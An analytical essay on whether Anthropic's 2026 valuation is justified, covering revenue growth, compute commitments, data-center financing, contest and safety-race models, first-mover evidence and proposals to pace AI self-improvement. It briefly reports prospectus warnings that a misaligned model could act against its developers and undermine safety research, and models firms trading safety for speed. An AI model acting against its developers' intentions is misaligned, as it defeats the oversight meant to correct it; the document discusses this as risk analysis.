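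Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, doubts that such exercises are worth doing. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that nobody can supply them for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. He may be right about the forecast, but a breakeven calculation avoids part of the problem because it only shows what buyers have to believe to justify the price.

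### The case that the price is fair

The best argument for the price is Anthropic's growth. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the figure a year earlier, and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Sales would have to grow 34 percent a year to get from that quarter's annual rate of $68 billion to $1.3 trillion in ten years, and they grew by more than 34 percent in the third quarter.

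*Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026), by the investment research company Trefis, adds that much of the growth comes from existing customers. On average, a client that spends $2 million in one year spends $10 million in the next. Trefis also prefers to measure Anthropic's market by wages rather than by the $1 trillion spent on software.

Large sales are also forecast much sooner than ten years from now. The case for a $2 trillion valuation relied on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. The valuation is therefore about ten times the revenue expected in two years. Tunguz's *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months* compares an earlier valuation of Anthropic with that of the software company Palantir. Anthropic was valued at 17 times its expected revenue for the next year and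 Palantir at 49 times, although Anthropic was growing almost three times as fast. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Palantir may be overpriced and needs far fewer chips.

The return on an investment in Anthropic depends on how long its growth lasts. Cape Fear Advisors calculated the ten-year return for a buyer who paid $2 trillion for the company, assuming that after next year its sales grew as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4 to 13.9 percent a year. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and revenue is only about $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2 to 4.5 percent a year, less than the roughly 5 percent on US government bonds.

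In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) gives three reasons for the slowdown: OpenAI took market share, Anthropic ran short of computing power, and some businesses moved to cheaper open models. If the shortage was the main cause, growth should pick up again as new data centers open. Losing customers would be a more lasting problem, especially as the five largest customers provide a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Damodaran's estimates of the markets for Uber and for online advertising both turned out far too low, which suggests he is not habitually optimistic. His figure of $1.48 trillion is therefore some evidence that a price of that order can be reasonable.

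Margins are less certain than sales. PitchBook (2026) calculated in the summer that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. At a gross margin below 35 percent, PitchBook's estimate of the company's value fell by 70 to 81 percent. At the same ratio of value to revenue, the December price would require roughly $770 billion to $1 trillion of revenue in 2030.

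### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Brookhart and colleagues had forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, says the company went from profit to loss because it rented computing capacity at short notice and at high prices. Computing costs were 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter.

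The loss somewhat overstates the problem. It includes about $2 billion that Anthropic set aside to match employees' donations to charity. The research company Sacra also reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year.

The larger risk is what Anthropic has agreed to pay later. Its November 10 filing lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations that run until 2045, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year.

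In the third quarter, revenue was 1.72 times the cost of computing, which left a small loss. At the same ratio, spending $106 billion a year on computing would require about $183 billion of annual revenue, 2.7 times the present rate. Anthropic would easily reach this if the forecast for 2028 is right.

If Anthropic falls short, it can't just cancel its computing contracts. It owes minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, even for capacity it never uses (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic does have time to adjust, because its $114 billion of cash and the $79 billion it received from the offering would pay for almost two years of computing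 at $106 billion a year, even with no revenue.

### What the cloud companies are spending

Anthropic's suppliers have to build data centers before they can rent them out. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $650 billion for the year, up from roughly $400 billion in 2025. Some of this money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined sales running at about $100 billion a year.

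A breakeven calculation can also start from the capital invested. Tunguz puts chips at 60 to 65 percent of the cost of an AI data center. Suppose chips account for 60 percent of the $650 billion and last five years, while the buildings and power equipment last twenty. To recover one year's spending with a 10 percent return, the owners need about $133 billion a year. If they spend the same amount each year for five years, they need about $670 billion a year by the end, before they pay for electricity, staff or research. The owners can also earn this money indirectly, for example when AI makes Meta's advertising more effective, so sales of AI services don't have to cover all of it.

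Compared with the size of the economy, the AI boom is larger than the telecom boom but much smaller than the British railway mania.

| Building boom | Yearly spending as share of GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | about 7% |
| American telecom companies, 2000 | about 1.2% |
| Four American cloud companies, 2026 plans | about 2% |

The figure for AI compares the four companies' worldwide spending with American GDP, so it overstates the burden on the American economy, but it also leaves out spending by every other builder. A boom's share of GDP suggests how much other business would suffer if the building stopped, but it doesn't show whether investors are overpaying.

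The four companies have paid for most of their spending out of profits, but lenders are becoming more important. In July 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centers by 2028. It expected the large cloud companies to pay about $1.4 trillion of that from their own cash and lenders to provide at least $1.1 trillion, or about 40 percent.

Some of the debt doesn't appear on the balance sheet of the company that uses the chips. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were reportedly arranging about $36 billion of debt for a new company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would protect the lenders holding the safest part of the debt against a fall in the chips' resale value.

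### Why chips leave less behind

Those lenders have reason to worry about resale value. A railroad can use a well-kept line for a century, and much of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still usable when demand caught up. AI chips fail more often under constant heavy use, but they lose value mostly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. An owner can rent out an old chip only at a price that competes with the new ones, and once that price no longer covers the electricity, the chip is worthless even if it still works.

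Suppose an investor puts $100 billion into equipment and wants a 10 percent return. If the equipment lasts 25 years, it has to earn $11 billion a year after running costs. If it lasts only five, it has to earn $26 billion a year. If its rental income also drops by a quarter each year, about as fast as chip rents fell from 2023 to 2025, it has to earn $41 billion in the first year. A chip that sits idle for its first two years because demand is late can never make up the loss, whereas fiber could sit unused until demand arrived and still earn income.

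A shortage of computing capacity slows this decline. Anthropic paid $5 billion for short-term capacity in a single quarter because it could not get enough on better terms, and when capacity is this scarce, owners can find customers even for old chips. The risk for owners is that the shortage ends just as many new data centers open.

Buildings, power lines and cooling systems make up the other 35 to 40 percent of the cost, and after a crash later owners could still use them with new chips. The knowledge gained in training today's models would also survive, much of it in published research and open-weight models. But whoever bought a failed data center cheaply would soon have to spend heavily on chips, whereas the buyers of bankrupt fiber networks did not have to replace the cable.

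### Who gains and who loses

An investment can lose money for its shareholders and still benefit society, as the telecom collapse showed. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centers, with $600 billion from shareholders and $400 billion from lenders, and AI's users receive $2 trillion of consumer surplus. If the data centers earn $700 billion in present value, lenders get all their money back, shareholders lose half of theirs, and society gains $1.7 trillion. If the data centers earn only $300 billion, shareholders lose everything and lenders lose a quarter, but society still gains $1.3 trillion.

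The reverse can happen too. If AI replaces workers who don't find other jobs, shareholders can do very well while society gains little.

*The AI bubble question* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Those who bought then could still profit even if the company lost most of its present value. Those who bought in December 2026 need something close to Damodaran's best case to profit. They also have little say in how the company uses their money, because the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and Anthropic's legal form allows it to put other aims ahead of profit.

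Losses among lenders would probably do more damage than losses among shareholders, because a lender that isn't repaid may be unable to pay its own debts. Damodaran gives Anthropic's credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could also lose money, since they are building capacity they expect Anthropic to pay for.

Some of the people who could lose money on AI never chose to invest in it. Anthropic is about to join the Nasdaq 100 index, according to the German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026). Funds that track the index will then have to buy Anthropic's shares, whatever the price, with the savings of people who may not know they own them. If a utility builds a power plant for a data center that later closes, the utility's other customers may also have to pay for the plant through their bills, unless the data center's owner has guaranteed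 the cost.

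## How a large expected prize drives racing

When several companies compete for the same overestimated market, they can together spend more than the market is worth. The economist Gordon Tullock analyzed such contests in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), which was about spending money to win government favors. In the simplest version, n equal rivals compete for one prize of value V. Each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a lottery, and nobody gets their money back.

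If a company spends x while its rivals together spend y, its expected profit is V × x ÷ (x + y) − x. It keeps adding money as long as another dollar raises its expected winnings by more than a dollar. When no company can gain by changing its own spending, each spends V(n − 1) ÷ n², so

total spending = (n − 1)V ÷ n

Five companies that expect a prize of $1 trillion therefore spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. If the winner can keep only $200 billion, they have spent four times the prize and lost $600 billion as a group. If they had known the true value, they would have spent $160 billion in total.

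Five rivals together spend 80 percent of what they think the prize is worth, so they lose money as a group if they overestimate it by more than 25 percent. Companies that confuse the value AI creates with what its sellers can keep could overestimate the prize by much more, since Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create.

The model assumes that the rivals are equally able, can raise any amount of money, and compete for a prize that one of them wins in full. In AI, though, a company that comes second can still sell its model and rent out its data centers. Extra spending may also have diminishing returns. If a company has to quadruple its spending to double its weight in the lottery, the five spend $400 billion instead of $800 billion.

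Companies in such a contest compete for the difference between winning and losing. If the winner of a $1 trillion market gets $400 billion and the other four companies get $150 billion each, that difference is $250 billion, and the five together spend only $200 billion to win it. Believing that one company will take the whole market can therefore increase spending as much as overestimating the market's size.

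In this model, an overconfident rival is a reason for a company to spend less, although companies often defend their spending by pointing to a rival's. Two companies that both value the prize at $200 billion spend $50 billion each. If one of them comes to believe the prize is worth $1 trillion, it raises its spending to $139 billion, and the other does best to cut its own to $28 billion.

### Trading caution for speed

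A company can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

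Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. By lowering its safety a little, by ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it has a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, so it also adds ε ÷ n to its risk of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is above 1, the teams take every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 1. At that value, the largest possible lead in capability is just enough to make up for taking full precautions.

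| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

These percentages show what makes a race more dangerous, but they are not forecasts. More teams and more hostility raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk also rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead.

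More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If capability matters much more than caution (μ = 6, with e = 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The model doesn't include a market, but a market estimate can enter it through enmity, e. If winning is worth V to a company, losing is worth nothing, and a disaster costs the company D, then e = V ÷ (V + D). When V and D are both $1 trillion, e is 0.5, and five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, run a 60 percent risk of disaster. If they learn that the prize is worth only $200 billion and D stays the same, e falls to 0.17 and they take every precaution.

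D includes only the company's own losses, which may be a small part of the damage. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) looks for conditions under which rival AI developers would keep an agreement to slow down. The usual answer in game theory is that they will if cheating costs them more later than it gains them now. Suppose each company earns $20 billion a year by cooperating, while a cheater earns $100 billion once and then $5 billion a year, because everyone starts racing. At a discount rate of 10 percent, cooperating is worth $220 billion and cheating $150 billion, so the agreement holds. But the threat of a later race can't deter a company that expects to win a $1 trillion market permanently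 by cheating.

### Does the first to arrive take the market?

The fear of coming second can outweigh a good reason to wait. A company might have a choice between releasing a system now, with a 10 percent chance of ruinous failure, and spending six more months on it to cut that chance to 2 percent. If the delay costs 5 percent of the system's value, a company without rivals will wait, because waiting gives 93 percent of the full value (0.98 × 0.95) and releasing now gives 90 percent. But if waiting gives a rival even a 4 percent chance of arriving first and taking everything, the company does better to release now. If coming second would cost the company only a tenth of the value, it should wait even when the rival has a 30 percent chance of arriving first.

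The best-known evidence on how much of a market the first company keeps is *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), by the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis. The paper used publications from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. It found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed, only 11 percent still led their markets, and their average market share was 10 percent. Earlier studies had found average shares about three times as high, but they mostly asked surviving companies whether they had been first.

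The companies that led while a market was taking off did much better than the pioneers. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, only 8 percent of them failed, and their average market share was 28 percent. Procter & Gamble, for example, launched Pampers more than two decades after Chux opened the market for disposable diapers. This comparison favors the later companies, though, because Golder and Tellis selected them for having already succeeded.

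William Robinson and Sungwook Min made a fairer comparison, among makers of industrial goods, in *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?* (2002). Over ten years, 66 percent of pioneers survived, compared with 48 percent of early followers. In 2006 they and Manohar Kalwani found that pioneers were safer than followers when the product was a modest improvement on existing ones, but often failed first when it was really new.

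Survival doesn't guarantee profit either. William Boulding and Markus Christen concluded in 2003 that pioneers earned more than followers at first but less in the long run, because their costs stayed higher. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005) that a lasting lead is least likely when both the technology and the market are changing quickly, as they now are in AI.

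A few companies can end up with most of a market, as Google and Facebook did in online advertising. But neither Google's search engine nor Facebook's social network was the first of its kind. A company that expects a single winner in AI therefore has good reason to want the best product when the market matures, but less reason to release a product a few months before its rivals.

### AI that speeds up AI research

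A leading AI model might widen its developer's lead by speeding up research, which a product like diapers can't do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop," in which models build and train their successors. It reports that the company's engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation.

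Faster progress can widen a lead even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If models double in ability every 12 months, the leader's model is 1.4 times as capable as that of a developer six months behind. If they double every three months, it is four times as capable. A customer might then no longer consider the follower's model a substitute.

But followers speed up too, because they also use AI in their research and can learn from the leader's products. Anthropic disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of that revenue to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Computer chips are a partial precedent. Engineers have for decades designed new chips on computers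 that run on older ones, yet Intel still lost its lead.

No company appears to have a secure lead in the 2026 market. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models were less useful in practice than its rivals'. But that evidence comes from a time when AI research is only partly automated and people still direct most of it. Nobody has yet observed a company that has automated the whole process, so the record of past pioneers can't rule out a lasting lead for a company that does.

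### What the companies say about racing

According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, closing the loop is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it. Rijo reports that in an amended version, Anthropic added that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically faster progress due to AI.

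Anthropic also tells investors in its prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic's models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and Nolan reports the company's warning that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could undermine that work. A prospectus is a legal document in which companies list every risk they can think of, so the warnings don't show how likely Anthropic considers these outcomes.

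Employees of rival companies have described the same pressure. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who also help create this pressure.

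Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would mostly change which company is ahead (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay). This holds in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team that becomes more careful on its own mainly raises the chance that a less careful team wins.

In November 2026 Amodei went a little further than this position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace development generally. The law would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed the main training of its next model by at least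 six weeks, from November to January.

If models doubled in ability every three months, a developer that paused for 90 days would fall a full doubling behind a rival that didn't, and one that paused for 14 days would fall about 11 percent behind. The actual loss would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the pause. Anthropic has so far accepted a small part of the delay that it wants the law to impose on everyone.

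Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, Parekh notes. A few hours' trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence of how investors saw the announcement, and they may have welcomed the prospect of a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Anthropic also has more legal freedom to slow down than most companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose.

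### Who profits from a slowdown

Critics object that established companies benefit when competitors agree to slow down or persuade a government to require it. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, or using the law to keep out competition.

The contest model partly supports this objection. Five companies that spend $800 billion on a $1 trillion prize expect to keep $200 billion between them. If they all agree to halve their spending, each has the same chance of winning as before, and together they keep $600 billion. The agreement would be worth $400 billion to them even if it made nobody safer. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." This gives companies a good reason to join, but it is also what worries the critics.

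Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on what it costs and which companies it restricts. If outside evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue but could ruin a start-up with $100 million, unless the law exempted small developers. A speed limit on the strongest models helps followers instead, because the leader has to wait while they catch up. Companies could also use a safety agreement as cover for fixing prices or dividing up customers. A government could reduce that danger by setting the delay itself and leaving the companies free to compete on everything else.

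Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If that is wrong, a wait of two or three months is too short, regardless of who profits from it.

### Racing for reasons other than money

Some people would want to race even if AI companies could never make money. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government that fears losing a war cares little about what share of AI's value goes to the companies selling it, and it can't use the record of market estimates to judge whether its fear is justified.

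The history of weapons is a better guide, though it too includes overestimates. The atomic bomb mattered as much as its builders expected. But in the late 1950s, American forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States built up its own forces partly in response. By late 1961, American officials knew that the Soviets had only a handful.

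Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the military case for racing undermines itself. If superhuman AI would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it builds such a system, and a system that powerful would be hard for its own makers to control. They conclude that governments face a problem of trust, because each would prefer to stop if it could be sure the others had. Their argument is weaker if AI gives a country a useful but limited advantage, because rivals have less reason to start a war over it.

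Others race to keep a less careful company from leading. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top," in which its example pushes rivals to adopt better safety practices. He concedes that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

This argument for joining the race depends on how much the added competition raises the risk. Suppose a careless leader would have a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careful one a 5 percent chance. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 15 to 10 percent. But if the added competition raises both companies' risks by more than half, the overall risk rises above 15 percent. Every company can also believe that it is the careful one, and then they all race for the same reason.

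A company that wants to lead for the sake of safety still has to pay for its computers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus, mostly from investors who want a return. If investors lowered their estimate of the market, they would supply less money, whatever the company's motive for wanting to lead.

### A small share of a very large market

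Companies have good reason to enter a very large market even if, as the record suggests, they would capture only a small share of its value. A company that won 1 percent of a $30 trillion market and kept a fifth of that revenue as profit would earn $60 billion a year. Companies could use this figure to argue for haste, but it doesn't justify taking more risk to enter sooner.

At a discount rate of 10 percent, a profit of $60 billion a year forever is worth $600 billion, or $545 billion if it starts a year later. If a company can save that year by accepting an extra 5 percent chance of a disaster that destroys it, the hurried plan is worth $570 billion, which is more than waiting is worth. Waiting is worth more once the extra chance exceeds about 9 percent. This limit is the same whether the company expects to earn $6 billion a year or $600 billion, because the gain from hurrying and the possible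 loss both grow in proportion to the profit.

Society's calculation includes the users of AI and anyone a disaster would harm. If users gain ten times as much as the company earns, AI is worth $6.6 trillion to users and the company together, and getting it a year sooner adds $600 billion. Even with the extra 5 percent risk of disaster, society gains on average as long as the disaster would do less than $5.4 trillion of damage beyond the loss of the technology.

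Most of what a company gains by beating a rival comes at the rival's expense. A company that hurries and arrives one month earlier may win the whole $600 billion, but society gains only about $52 billion from getting the technology a month sooner. The extra 5 percent risk of disaster from hurrying costs society $330 billion, even if a disaster harms nobody outside the market.
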